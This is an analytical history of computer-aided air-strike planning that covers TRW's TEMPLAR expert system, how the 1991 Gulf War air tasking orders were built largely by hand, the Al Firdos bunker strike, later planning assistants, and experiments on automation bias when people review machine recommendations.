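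The program marked ownership by frame rather than by field, so if a user filled in any field of a mission, the whole mission belonged to the user until they cleared every field. TRW did this because the entries in a mission depend on each other. A bomb load that suits an F-111 may not fit an F-16, so it is risky to protect the load but let the program change the aircraft.

This rule had a drawback that the report does not discuss. Suppose the program has planned a mission of four F-16s and chosen their bomb load, and a planner changes the four to six without looking at the load. The whole mission is now marked as the planner's, so the load is protected along with the number of aircraft, although the program picked it and nobody has checked it. Anyone who later used the marks to find out which decisions a person had made would wrongly include the load.

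The sharing worked best in the package planner, which treated a user's entry as the only possible value for that field and searched for compatible values for the other fields. If a user entered F-111s for an attack, the program considered only bases, loads and tankers that suited F-111s.

The flow planner did much less. It didn't change the user's missions, but it ignored them when it built its schedule. A user might enter a patrol for 10:00 because a particular squadron was free then. According to the report, the flow planner would still try to supply the full set of patrols, so the area could end up with double cover at 10:00 while another area had too little. TRW had looked at adjusting the schedule to the user's entries, but allowing for small differences in timing became too complicated.

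The user could enter tanker missions or fuel requirements in the refuelling planner, and the program planned around them. But it planned either all of the refuelling or none of it, so a user who disliked one tanker route could not have the program replan only that route.

If a user's entries made a plan impossible to complete, TEMPLAR left the unfinished version in place and tried to produce its own version beside it. The program could then carry on without overruling anyone, but a conflict between a person and the program could stay in the draft until somebody dealt with it.

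Many people work on an air tasking order, so TEMPLAR ran on a network of workstations that shared one knowledge base. The software prevented two people from changing the same item at once, and each user's job determined which forms they could open. Siska and colleagues thought a single workstation might be able to plan an order but would be useless in a real headquarters.

They also thought that real users would seldom ask the program to plan everything. A later Air Force program, the Advanced Planning System, left the assembly to people too. According to Route Fifty's *Intelligence systems designers combat wartime snafus* (1996), it combined intelligence, target data, weapons options and fuel supplies into menus of options, and planners built an order by clicking on them.

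### What the program checked

TEMPLAR checked entries in four ways. The table gives an example of each. The first is invented and the others come from the report.

| Check | Example |
|---|---|
| Format | A user types 2510 as a time, and the program refuses it because there is no hour 25 |
| Meaning | A user enters a bomb load that the program does not know, and it asks whether to add the new name |
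| Consistency | A unit has more missions than aircraft, and the program warns the user |
| Constraint | A user assigns KC-135 tankers as fighter escorts, and the program warns that they are unsuitable |

The format check ran on every keystroke. The consistency check used "demons", small procedures that start when somebody stores a value. One demon recorded which aircraft were on which missions and when. Such bookkeeping is tedious for people and easy for a computer, and Siska and colleagues considered it well beyond ordinary manual skill.

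The checks on meaning and on constraints were less reliable. If a tired user mistyped the name of a load and answered yes to the program's question, the knowledge base would contain a load that did not exist. Constraints could catch only the mistakes somebody had anticipated, and work on the knowledge base had started late, leaving little time to write constraints. According to the report, the delivered version did not have enough constraints "to eliminate need for thorough review by skilled planners".

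TEMPLAR did not warn the user when an order would use more weapons than a base had in stock. A user could easily have assumed that it did, because the program broke each aircraft's load down into individual bombs and missiles and added up how many of each type the order would use at every base. A form displayed both the total and the stock, and the user had to compare them.

Suppose a base has 40 guided bombs and the draft uses 52. Every mission could have a valid time, a known load and a free aircraft of a suitable type, and the ground crews would still run out of bombs. A planner who had just seen the program flag an overworked squadron could reasonably expect it to flag the shortage too.

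Other builders tried checking finished plans as a separate task. *INSPECT* describes a program that critiqued air campaign plans by testing their consistency in several respects. Such a program can check how the parts of a plan fit together even if it produced none of them.

### 250 pages of reasons

The package planner could explain its choices in English, in the terms Air Force planners used. For a full order, the explanation typically ran about 250 pages. At two minutes a page, reading it would take more than eight hours, and planners would have another order to prepare for the next day.

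TRW was concerned about the length but did not shorten it, because a shorter version might mislead the reader. It assumed that users would look up the decisions that interested them and skip the rest. That works when a planner already has a question, such as why a target near the coast got F-16s instead of F-111s, but it is much less useful for finding a mistake that nobody suspects. If only one page shows signs of a serious error, a planner who reads 10 of the 250 pages at random has a 4 per cent chance of seeing it.

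The program could also save the explanation in a file, but TRW delivered it with that option switched off, and only a programmer could turn it on. Siska and colleagues were unsure whether users would want the saved file, though someone investigating a failed mission a week later probably would have.

Only some parts of TEMPLAR could produce explanations. When a user's entry broke a constraint, a window opened with the reason. TRW had rewritten most of the constraints and preferences in a form that ran much faster but could not produce explanations, so the program sometimes gave a ranked list of options without reasons for the ranking. TRW considered also keeping the original form for explanations, but did not pursue the idea.

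The contract called for a way to give the program instructions in typed English, and TRW built five large grammars for it. The program took an average of 30 seconds to interpret a sentence. Experienced planners could choose a command from a menu in far less time, and the team concluded that these planners would hardly use the feature even if it were instant.

### Copied habits and awkward hours

Some of TEMPLAR's odd behaviour came from copying the experts too closely. After planning an attack, it added a reconnaissance flight to any package whose tankers had enough spare fuel and refuelling capacity, whether or not anyone wanted photographs of the target.

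The Ninth Air Force's planners did the same thing on purpose. They built the packages before the day's list of reconnaissance requests arrived, using placeholder reconnaissance flights that they later swapped for the real ones. If they had waited for the list, other flights might have used up the fuel.

Placeholder flights suited people who planned on paper. A computer could have recorded that 15,000 pounds of fuel at a tanker was reserved, without inventing a flight. Because TEMPLAR copied the placeholders, staff had to replace them. If they missed one, the order would send a crew into danger to photograph something nobody had asked about. TEMPLAR added the flight only because it fitted, so the program's explanation could not have revealed the mistake.

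The experts would at least have recognised that fault, but errors in how the program handled time were harder to see. The first design did not clearly separate a moment, such as 23:30, from a length of time, and it coped badly with orders that ran past midnight. If a tanker mission ran from 23:30 to 01:15, a program that compared only the clock times would calculate that the mission ended about 22 hours before it began, and it might offer the same tanker for another job at midnight.

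TRW replaced the design, but some programmers had written code that accessed the old time records directly instead of using the standard procedures. That code did not adapt to the change, which caused several deep-seated bugs that the team found only late in the project. TEMPLAR compared times to decide whether an aircraft was free, so such bugs could affect almost anything in an order.

The program also could not identify targets that called for an exceptionally large attack, which planners called a "gorilla package", because it lacked the necessary information. It did not add tankers to the standard supply when the packages ran short.

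Replanning was missing because the contract specifically prohibited TRW from working on it. A user could change a package and run the automated planner again, but had to complete the forms describing the general situation before planning began. TEMPLAR then locked those forms, so the user could not even move the areas where the tankers flew. The program had no way to carry such a change through to the missions it had already planned.

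The programmers believed they could have added this, and described the work as large but straightforward. Parts of the program already did something similar. They may have been right, though they had also underestimated how much contact with users the project needed. The restriction was serious for a headquarters at war. If an enemy advance forced the tankers to move at noon, the program would have been little help in repairing the plan it had produced at nine, however good that plan was.

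### What the acceptance tests established

The Rome laboratory accepted TEMPLAR in October 1988 after three rounds of testing and demonstration.

| Event | Place and date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Technical evaluation | TRW's own laboratory, date not given | Technical goals in a test plan of 1 August 1988 |
| Demonstration | Rome, 18–21 October 1988 | Features the government had not yet seen, and some of the technical goals |
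| Acceptance test | Rome, the same week | The acceptance procedure in the test plan |

The demonstration included all four planners, the constraint checks, and simulated links to other computer systems. Siska and colleagues do not list the technical goals or report how the program scored on them. They also do not say how many orders TEMPLAR produced, whether any experienced planner judged the results, or which scenario the testers used. TEMPLAR could load at least two scenarios, called Blue Flag and CalNeva.

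Acceptance therefore shows that the laboratory was satisfied that TRW had delivered what the contract required, not that the orders were good. The links to other systems show how much meeting the contract could differ from producing good orders. The report lists two links in the final version as complete to their specifications, one for bringing in data on enemy forces and the other for sending the finished order to the Air Force's existing computer system.

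According to the same report, TRW could not test either link with the real system. The test data for the incoming link arrived too late, and TRW could not get the information it needed to test the outgoing one. Siska and colleagues warned that staff might have to type the data in by hand, which would defeat much of the purpose of automation. Typing by hand would also have created more chances for errors that the planners would then treat as facts.

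According to the report, TEMPLAR could meet the contract's speed requirements as long as the weaponeering options matched the available aircraft reasonably well, but those requirements were poorly defined and probably did not reflect what users needed. The contractor measured how long the program took to plan, but a headquarters cares about how long people and the program take together, including time spent reviewing and correcting the draft. Siska and colleagues recommended measuring that instead.

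They gave no figures for it, and planning time was still a concern long afterwards. *AFRL's 'Fight Tonight' to Prototype AI and Gaming Tech for Attack Planning* (Waterman, 2021) reported that the Air Force's laboratory in Rome, New York, was looking for ways to combine artificial intelligence with gaming technology to plan complex air attacks much faster.

Siska and colleagues found the package planner fairly effective, naive in some respects and elaborate in others, but could not say whether its plans would work in unusual situations. They argued in a footnote that this was not a limitation of TEMPLAR as a whole, because a person could make any decision at any time.

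That is true only if the person recognises the unusual situation. A blank field shows the planner that a decision is needed. But when the program fills every field with something plausible, a planner who is free to change anything still has to find the weak decision among hundreds of missions, with 250 pages of explanation and an incomplete set of checks to go on.

The report's account of the project's gaps ends with questions TRW could not answer, including how to validate the knowledge in such a system, how to add new methods once it is in use, and how to judge its performance. Siska and colleagues thought only trials under operational conditions could settle these questions. They proposed a period after delivery in which users and programmers would work together to expand the knowledge base and fix faults that appeared under a realistic load.

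The final report does not describe a blind comparison, like the MYCIN team's, of orders drafted with and without TEMPLAR. The Ninth Air Force had a copy of the program and the planners needed to run one.

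## The 1991 Gulf War: what was automated and what planners did by hand

The Ninth Air Force headquarters, which had supplied TEMPLAR's experts, went to war a little over two years after the Rome laboratory accepted the program. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and Lt. Gen. Charles Horner, who commanded the Ninth Air Force, set up his headquarters in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. From there he directed the air forces of the American-led coalition in a campaign that began on 17 January 1991 and lasted 43 days. His staff worked out the attacks largely with pencil, paper and telephone. They used a computer system to store the finished order, put it into a standard format and send it out.

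The main official history is the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), directed by the civilian scholar Eliot Cohen. It describes the planning cycle hour by hour and gives no sign that TEMPLAR or any other expert system planned a strike.

### From a pencilled line to a cockpit

Coalition aircraft flew an average of 2,847 sorties a day. Brig. Gen. Buster Glosson ran the planning cell from a basement in the Royal Saudi Air Force headquarters, where plywood walls divided a room of about 30 by 50 feet into eight offices. The cell had begun before the war as a secret group called the Black Hole, and people kept using that name.

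Each order covered 24 hours of flying. This was the normal timetable for preparing one:

| Local time | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 08:00 to 18:00 | Planning cell | Chose targets and drafted the attack plan |
| Day 1, 18:00 to day 2, 04:30 | Night targeting cell | Chose weapons and aiming points, grouped aircraft into packages |
| Day 2, 04:30 to 18:00 | Order staff | Arranged tankers and airspace, typed in the order |
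| Day 2, 18:00 to day 3, 05:00 | Flying units | Planned their own missions |
| Day 3, from 05:00 | Aircrews | Flew the missions |

Glosson's officers started from the guidance of Gen. Norman Schwarzkopf, the theatre commander, relayed through Horner, along with the night's intelligence and whatever damage reports had come in. Their target categories came largely from Instant Thunder, a plan that a Pentagon staff group called Checkmate had drawn up in August 1990. Checkmate had first decided which categories mattered, such as leadership, air defences and electricity, and then used intelligence to find particular sites in each.

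Planners first wrote each attack by hand as a line with six entries: the time over the target, a mission number, the target's reference number in an intelligence database, a code for its category, a short description, and the number and type of aircraft. One line in the plan for 21 January is for a single F-117 stealth aircraft to attack the Ministry of Defence at 02:00. Staff typed the lines into a personal computer as the plan grew, and Glosson signed the result. The plan for the first day of the war was only 21 pages long, according to a Defense Department report quoted in *An Independent Evaluation of Information Systems Support of the Joint Forces Air* (Kincaid and Poligala, 1993).

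During the night, other officers turned each line into instructions a crew could fly, working informally and without a checklist. The B-52 specialist, for example, went over the bombers' targets with intelligence officers to catch obvious errors, arranged escorts, and filled in a worksheet for each attack. One worksheet, for an attack by six B-52s on 9 February, lists the recommended bombs, supporting aircraft, refuelling instructions, aiming points, and a probability of destruction taken from the standard weapons manuals. The specialist then telephoned the bomber units to tell them what to expect.

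Radar-hunting F-4Gs were scarce, so the officers timed the attacks to let the available F-4Gs support as many packages as possible. Anyone who moved one attack had to check how the change affected the others. TRW had built TEMPLAR's package planner for this kind of work, but people in Riyadh did it overnight by hand.

At 04:30 the night cell handed the worksheets to the staff who produced the order. They still had to fit in the tankers, which was difficult because so many aircraft shared the airspace. One part of the finished order listed the missions and their targets, and the other gave instructions on matters such as radio frequencies, routes and search and rescue. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Responsive Air Support*, Schwarzkopf had also put Horner in charge of air defence and airspace, so a single order could cover all the forces.

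Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* describes a 600-page printout of the order, and the U.S. Air Force survey mentions orders of about 1,000 pages, though not every day. On the normal timetable, an aircraft would reach a target 45 to 69 hours after Glosson's officers picked it at 08:00 on day 1, which gave mobile targets plenty of time to move.

### What the computer did

The order staff typed the worksheets into the Computer Assisted Force Management System (CAFMS), which held the order in the military's standard message format and sent it to terminals at Air Force units. Kincaid and Poligala say the software also helped build and review mission schedules and keep track of resources. Neither source describes it as choosing targets or matching aircraft to them; people had made those decisions before the data reached CAFMS.

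Whether anyone used TEMPLAR is less certain. The indexes to the U.S. Air Force survey's reports on planning and on command and control do not list it, but an index can miss a passing mention. The survey's researchers warned that improvised groups, some of which left few records, had done much of the work, and that officers had settled a great deal over secure telephones. Someone could have tried TEMPLAR in the months before the war without leaving a record.

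It is much less likely that TEMPLAR drafted the orders that crews flew. The survey reproduces a pencil draft of an attack plan and a worksheet, and it names the groups who turned the draft into the worksheet. Planners also had practical reasons not to use TEMPLAR. Its contract had ruled out work on replanning, and Siska and colleagues had been unable to test its link to the Air Force's order system.

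Glosson was enthusiastic about computers. Kincaid and Poligala quote him as telling a reporter in 1991 that "you must have the aid of computer mission planning" to use the capabilities that taxpayers had paid for. He named no program in that remark, and it fits software that helps a crew plan a flight at least as well as software that assembles a whole order, so it is not evidence that an expert system was used in Riyadh.

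### DART planned transport

In the Gulf War, the US military used the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) to schedule the movement of people and supplies and to check whether transport plans were feasible. DART was a success for AI planning, and people who argue that AI proved itself in the war often cite it, but it did not plan strikes.

Contractors built a prototype of DART in about eight weeks, and US Transportation Command received it around the start of the air war. Planners used it to plan the movement of forces from Europe to Saudi Arabia. According to a widely repeated claim, the savings from DART had by 1995 paid back everything DARPA had spent on AI research in the previous 30 years. Whether or not the claim is right, it concerns the cost of moving cargo. DART could affect a strike only indirectly, for example by helping to get bombs to a base in time.

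A program that plans transport is also easier to check than one that plans strikes. If it schedules a ship to carry more than it can hold, the error shows up in the schedule or at the dock. Planners in Riyadh, by contrast, often had to plan the next attack before they knew what the last one had achieved.

### Late orders and late changes

The system's weak points were mostly the handovers between groups of people. On 23 January Vice Adm. Stanley Arthur, who commanded the naval forces, complained to Horner that late orders had been "driving all of us to distraction" since the third day of the war. Horner replied that his staff was trying to get each order out 12 hours before it took effect. A unit with an attack at 05:00 normally had 11 hours to plan it, brief the crews and reach the target, but only five if the order arrived at midnight.

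The Navy's aircraft carriers had no CAFMS terminals and could not have accommodated them. The European and Pacific versions of the software were also incompatible, which was awkward for ships that moved between the two regions. Aircraft therefore had to carry paper copies of the order to the carriers every day. Arthur still thought the coordination in Riyadh was excellent, so his complaint was about speed, not the idea of a single order.

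Changes to the plan caused more trouble than distance did. Schwarzkopf met his staff at 19:00 each evening, after the planning cell had drafted its plan, and the meeting often led to changes. The night cell could include them while it was still filling in worksheets. After 04:30, someone had to tell the order staff, who worked elsewhere and in most cases never saw the attack plan. If nobody did, the order went out with an old time or target, and the mistake reached every unit supporting the attack.

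If the planning cell moved a bomber attack from 06:00 to 06:30 but corrected only the bombers' entry, the F-4Gs would still arrive at 06:00 and might be flying home for fuel when the bombers needed them. TEMPLAR's consistency checks might have caught some errors like this, but only if someone had entered the new time.

After an order was issued, another group, Combat Operations, handled changes to it. At first the group tracked them only in a handwritten logbook. Within the first week there were so many changes that staff introduced a form for adding, altering or cancelling a mission and for confirming that everyone affected knew. The U.S. Air Force survey uses the logbook as evidence because nothing better existed, but describes its accuracy as doubtful.

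Some commanders worked around the order. Lt. Gen. Royal Moore, who led the Marine Corps air units, said after the war that he had "kind of gamed" the process. He put a large number of sorties into the order and cancelled many of them, so that he had aircraft in the air to send wherever the ground battle required. This was a sensible response to a two-day cycle, but it meant that part of the order did not describe what anyone intended to do. A program that optimised the whole plan would have treated Moore's spare sorties as real demand for tankers and airspace.

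Glosson's planners had focused mostly on the first two days of the war and expected damage reports to guide them after that. The reports were slow and confused. Pilots filed an account of each mission, but no regular system passed these accounts to the planning cell. The cell did receive videotapes of bomb drops, but only three types of aircraft could record where their bombs hit. An expert system would have worked from the same reports. TATR assumed that an attack had worked if its report was missing, so it would have done no better.

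The campaign succeeded anyway, but that is weak evidence that this way of planning would hold up against a stronger enemy. At the end of 1991 Gen. Merrill McPeak, the Air Force chief of staff, said publicly that the command process might have collapsed under "really difficult combat conditions". Horner's staff had had more than five months to prepare, and the Iraqi air force did little to disrupt their work.

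### The Al Firdos bunker

On 13 February 1991 two F-117s bombed a bunker in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad that American planners called Al Firdos. Hundreds of civilians were sheltering inside, and the bombs killed most of them.

American officials said that the bunker was an active military command post and that they had not known civilians were spending the night there. They pointed to its camouflaged roof and to signs of military use. The Iraqi government said it was only a shelter. American officials knew that the bunker had served as a civil-defence shelter during Iraq's war with Iran in the 1980s. Human Rights Watch argued that, even if the bunker had become a command post, they should therefore have warned civilians that they no longer regarded it as a shelter.

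According to the official account, nobody had evidence of civilians in the bunker, so the planners made a reasonable decision with incomplete information. Human Rights Watch argues that the building's history was evidence, and that it gave the planners a reason to look harder or issue a warning before they took the absence of reports to mean that no civilians were there. Human Rights Watch has the better argument, because a family that enters a shelter after dark and leaves in the morning is easy to miss in daytime photographs.

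None of the usual checks on a plan would have revealed the mistake. The aircraft could reach the target, the bombs suited a hardened roof, and the timing worked. A weaponeer would have calculated a high damage expectancy. A specialist who read the same target file would probably have approved the attack, and a simulation would have recorded the loss of a command post. Even an assessment of the actual strike would have favoured the plan if it covered only physical damage, since the bombs went through the roof as intended.

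The planners did not know that people were inside, so a rule against bombing occupied shelters would not have helped. A more useful rule, if anyone had thought to write it, would have used the building's known history as a public shelter and required recent evidence of who used any such building at night. After the attack, commanders reviewed proposed targets in Baghdad much more closely, and strikes on the city fell sharply.

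### Planning research after the war

The Air Force first improved the systems it used to produce orders. Its new Contingency Theater Automated Planning System linked databases of aircraft, weapons, terrain and targets across a network of workstations. Route Fifty's *DOD task order system is ready for Iraq air strikes* (1998) reports that it replaced grease pencils and butcher paper, and that staff could now send the order to carriers by satellite. The officer in charge of the program called the change "the difference between night and day", which was probably a fair description of how orders were delivered. The new system still included CAFMS as a module.

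DARPA also paid for research on the earlier, less tidy stage of planning, when planners decide what a campaign is for. Researchers again found it hard to get an accurate account from the experts. For *Multi-Perspective Models of the Air Campaign Planning Process*, Kingston and Lydiard (1996) drew on documents, two former Air Force staff and four members of Checkmate. When Checkmate reviewed their draft, it called one section on how planning works "completely wrong". Kingston and Lydiard had written that the air commander stays out of planning apart from a daily briefing, but Checkmate replied that he leads it. They had also described the rules of engagement as never negotiable, and Checkmate said the rules are negotiable and change throughout a campaign.

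Kingston and Lydiard then prepared a corrected version. Their first draft had come from experienced people, including several from the group that reviewed it. A program built on that draft would have contained rules that its own experts rejected.

The Strategy Development Assistant, from the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, was a program for this early stage. Chalupsky and MacGregor (2002), in *Ontologies, Knowledge Bases and Knowledge Management*, describe the problem it addressed. Air planners had traditionally started from a list of targets, and the reasons for attacking each one tended to get lost. In the newer method, planners started from a broad objective and broke it down into narrower ones until each led to a task for particular aircraft. In 1991 Glosson's cell had linked its targets to objectives, but according to the U.S. Air Force survey, people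 outside the cell did not clearly understand how.

*Capturing Assumptions Underlying Planning Decisions*, by Russ and Valente, describes how the assistant worked. The planner selected an objective, such as protecting friendly shipping routes. The program searched a library of templates based on one expert's theory of air warfare and displayed one or more ways to divide the objective into parts. The planner picked one and edited it. Each proposed part came with the assumptions behind it, which the program checked against databases on the current situation.

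In their example, the program recommends defending the shipping routes against enemy attack because the enemy is able to damage them. It recommends leaving out a separate objective, defence against attack from the sea, because the enemy has no naval forces in range. A planner who knows better can respond in two ways:

- change the assumption, so that the program recalculates its recommendations
- leave the assumption alone and tick the box for the objective anyway

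If the planner changes the assumption to say that enemy ships are in range, the program recommends the extra objective and records the reason. When later intelligence shows that the ships have gone, the program can warn the planner that the reason no longer holds. If the planner simply ticks the box, the objective goes into the plan without a recorded reason, so the program cannot give this warning. Russ and Valente therefore preferred the first method, but allowed both because they did not expect the program always to be right.

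The screen also showed who had made each choice. Under "automatic", the program could add or remove an objective as the assumptions changed. Under "manual", only the planner could, but the program's recommendation stayed visible beside the planner's decision, so a reviewer could see where they disagreed. This was clearer than TEMPLAR, which marked a whole mission as the user's after a change to one field.

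Russ and Valente chose this design partly because military planners were wary of programs that produced a complete plan. Planners wanted to control each element and understand the reasons for it. They could ignore the assistant and work in the ordinary plan editor.

Recording assumptions would have helped with some of the difficulties of 1991, because an officer in another room could have seen why an objective was in the plan and what would make it obsolete. Recording them would not have solved the problem of Al Firdos. The assistant worked with broad objectives, not individual buildings, and a database that wrongly listed a bunker as purely military would have confirmed the assumption that no civilians used it.

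The assistant also depended on a shared vocabulary, because several research groups were building programs for the same planners. Chalupsky and MacGregor merged the groups' definitions into one collection of about 1,750 entries on subjects such as aircraft, objectives and time. They called the work "very painful" because the groups had described the same things in different ways. Courand and colleagues had predicted this difficulty in 1984, when they studied how to connect KNOBS to a program that ranked targets.

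The shared definitions let one program check another's work. In a demonstration, a planner changed an assumption in the assistant, which then recommended an objective, and the planner added it to the plan. INSPECT, the plan-checking program, examined the enlarged plan and reported a special need for fuel. Chalupsky and MacGregor write that INSPECT found errors in every air campaign plan it examined. That suggests such a check is useful, though they don't say in that passage how many plans it examined or how serious the errors were.

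Russ and Valente report no trial comparing planners' work with and without the assistant. They expected it to save time, and suggested that in an emergency a planner could enter very little, let the program break down several levels of objectives, and make all the corrections at the end. The planner would then have to review a large amount of the program's work at once, with the least time to do it.

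## Experiments on how people review a machine's recommendations

In all the planning systems described so far, a person had to approve the plan before anyone flew it. That protects against a bad plan only if the person can recognise one. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested whether people can recognise bad advice by giving them a machine's recommendation and recording what they do with it. Few of these experiments used officers who plan strikes, so most of the evidence comes from students and members of the public doing simplified tasks.

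Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, call errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning. A planner who trusted TEMPLAR to flag a shortage of bombs would have made this mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on the machine's bad advice, for example by approving one of TEMPLAR's unwanted reconnaissance flights.

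### Eight targeteers and a notebook

In 1989 a Virginia company called Decision Science Consortium asked Air Force targeteers to explain why an expert system had ranked its targets as it did. Tolcott, Lehner and Mullin (1989) describe the study in *User-Interaction with Self-Learning Systems*. They first tried the task on four people at Langley Air Force Base, planning to change the system's values between two problems and see whether anyone could detect the changes. This proved too difficult, so they cut the task to a single problem. A week later they ran the main study with eight targeteers from the Ninth Air Force, which had supplied TEMPLAR's experts. The eight had 2 to 12 years of targeting experience, averaging 4.8.

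The researchers used a storyboard, a notebook whose tabbed pages stood in for computer screens, instead of a running program. The simulated system used the same kinds of data and calculation as TPA, the Rome laboratory's program for ranking air bases. Its plan covered three days of attacks on 16 bases. The commander wanted control of the air by the end of the third day, so the value of attacking each part of a base changed as the deadline approached. For instance, an attack that takes two days to reduce enemy flying is worth more on the first day than on the last.

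For each day's top three bases, the targeteers picked from a list the factors that explained the high ranking. They then ordered the parts of each base by how much each part had contributed to that ranking. The researchers scored both tasks against answers they had worked out beforehand.

All eight people heard an explanation of the system and could look up the expert estimates it used. Four of them also had a one-page summary of its steps. Two people with the summary and two without it had maps and a separate data sheet for each base. The other four had tables that compared all the bases.

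| Correct answers | Four people with the summary | Four people without it |
|---|---|---|
| Factors behind the ranking | 111 of 172 (65%) | 96 of 172 (56%) |
| The same, without one misleading factor | 105 of 136 (77%) | 86 of 136 (63%) |
| Pairs of components in the right order | 130 of 220 (59%) | 107 of 220 (49%) |
| The same, without aircraft in the open | 90 of 140 (64%) | 77 of 140 (55%) |

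The group with the summary did better on every measure, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Individual scores in the first row ranged from 17 to 37 out of 43, so one unusually good or bad participant could account for the gap. Tossing a coin for each factor would give an average of 21.5, and three of the eight participants scored less than that. Tolcott and colleagues called their results "only suggestive", and eight participants are too few to establish their conclusion that a good understanding of the system matters more than displays that match the user's view of the problem.

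Looking at the underlying expert estimates did not clearly help either. The four people with comparison tables looked at them 153 times in total, and the four with maps did so 46 times, 43 of them by one person. The four people who used the estimates most included the two lowest scorers on the first measure and the second highest.

The researchers themselves did not notice two faults until they had scored the answers. One factor on the list could never be correct under the system's method, and nearly everyone had chosen it. The other fault was in the method: whenever a base had only one or two aircraft in the open, it gave a high rating to attacking them. Tolcott and colleagues admitted that this contradicted any reasonable answer.

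The formulas in the paper's appendix suggest that this happened because the system sent fewer attackers when there was less to attack, but apparently did not reduce the expected benefit. Suppose that ten F-16s attacking ten parked aircraft would cut a base's sorties by 10 per cent. If only one aircraft were parked in the open, the system would assign one F-16 and still predict a 10 per cent cut, so a poor target would appear to offer a large benefit for few attackers.

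The targeteers had to explain the list, and the scoring treated the system's ranking as correct, so someone who rejected the absurd rating would have lost marks. The study measured how well people understood the system, not whether they would have caught a bad plan. The targeteers were willing to disagree with the system. Several objected to its criteria, and they typically worked out their own answer before asking why the system's was different.

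### Redirecting missiles in flight

The Tactical Tomahawk was a new version of the U.S. Navy's long-range cruise missile that an operator could redirect in flight. One strike might include up to 128 missiles. If a mobile missile launcher suddenly appeared, the operator would have minutes to decide which missile to divert to it.

Mary Cummings, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how much of this decision to give to a computer. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, she and Guerlain used a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it decides and acts without telling anyone. The experiment compared a version without recommendations to one that ranked the candidate missiles. Cummings and Guerlain labelled these levels 1 and 2, although a ranked shortlist fits their description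 of level 3 better.

The participants were 64 students at the University of Virginia, who had about 90 minutes of training and passed a quiz that six others failed. Each worked from a printed table showing which missiles could reach which targets and how much time remained to redirect them. In only one of the two trials, the table also had circles ranking three possible missiles, from white for a poor match to black for the best. Half of the students also received intelligence that the ranking did not take into account and that made its first choice wrong.

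Students decided faster with the ranking. The effect was large: the ranking accounted for about 37 per cent of the variation in decision time that other factors in the analysis did not explain (partial eta squared = 0.374). The ranking did not significantly change the overall number of correct answers. But students who saw a wrong ranking, which conflicted with the intelligence, made significantly more mistakes than those who saw a right one (p = 0.024), and they decided just as quickly.

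The students with the wrong ranking also had an extra piece of information to consider, which made their problem harder and may have caused some of their mistakes. Cummings and Guerlain do not report how well people handled the same information without a ranking. They acknowledged that their test did not prove that the advice caused the errors, but thought the risk serious enough to change the design.

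In the next version, the computer still found the missiles that could reach a target with enough fuel and the right warhead, but no longer ranked them. KNOBS had done both jobs for its planner. Leaving the ranking to a person makes sense, because checking fuel for 128 missiles is tedious and has a definite answer, but choosing the best missile may depend on a warning that another target is about to appear, and the computer might not have that warning.

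Cummings and Guerlain also cite a study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Compared with pilots who had no computer advice, those with accurate advice did better and those with wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder recommended showing pilots the state of the aircraft instead of telling them what to do, unless the advice was perfectly reliable.

### Consent and veto

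At level 5 of the scale, the computer acts only after a person approves. At level 6, it acts unless a person stops it within a set time. Both levels are forms of human control, and the difference between them matters most when the person is busy.

Suppose a program proposes 50 attacks, one of them on a target that headquarters has just cancelled, and the operator is busy when that attack comes up. The attack waits if the program needs the operator's consent, but goes ahead if the operator only has a veto. Requiring consent may also delay any of the other 49 attacks, and some of the targets will move. It adds little protection if the operator approves everything without looking, which is the concern behind disputed reports that Israeli officers approved targets in Gaza within seconds.

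One plan can involve both. A commander had to consent to a TEMPLAR order as a whole, but any flight the program had added stayed in the order unless somebody removed it.

Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested a veto system for releasing weapons. Twelve people, most of them students or military personnel, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. There were four versions of the software, with three people using each:

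- a table of the schedule
- a colour-coded timeline
- a timeline that predicted busy periods and recommended changes
- a timeline with automatic arming and firing, which gave the operator up to 30 seconds to veto each action

In the first three versions, the operator armed and fired the weapons. None of the versions proposed a shot and waited for approval, so the experiment did not directly compare veto with consent.

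Occasionally a text message removed a target from the plan, and the operator had to stop the attack on it. Across all four versions, participants destroyed seven wrong targets in about 36 chances (roughly 19 per cent) in the sessions with 13 unexpected events, and one in about 24 chances (roughly 4 per cent) in the sessions with 7.

The software versions did not differ significantly in these errors. People using the veto version made more of them than people using either of the other timelines, although they scored highest on questions about the current situation. Cummings and Mitchell took this as evidence of automation bias and advised against veto systems for releasing weapons. Their advice is sensible given the harm a mistake could do, but the evidence is weak. People using the plain table, which had no automatic firing, also made more errors than people using those two timelines.

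The version that predicted busy periods caused an unexpected problem. Its display made all forecasts look equally certain, although those for the next five minutes were fairly reliable and those for 10 to 15 minutes ahead were much less so. In the busier sessions, operators using it tried to fix every predicted conflict by requesting delays, neglected what was happening at the time, and got the worst scores of the four groups.

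Cummings and Mitchell also summarise two earlier studies by Ruff and colleagues, in which people supervised up to four drones. In the first, consent led to better performance than either manual control or veto. In the second, the researchers found no difference.

### Advice from a robot that guessed

More recent experiments have had many more participants. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), people played a drone operator advised by a robot. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then came back without its mark, and they had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could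 make mistakes, but they did not know its advice was random.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

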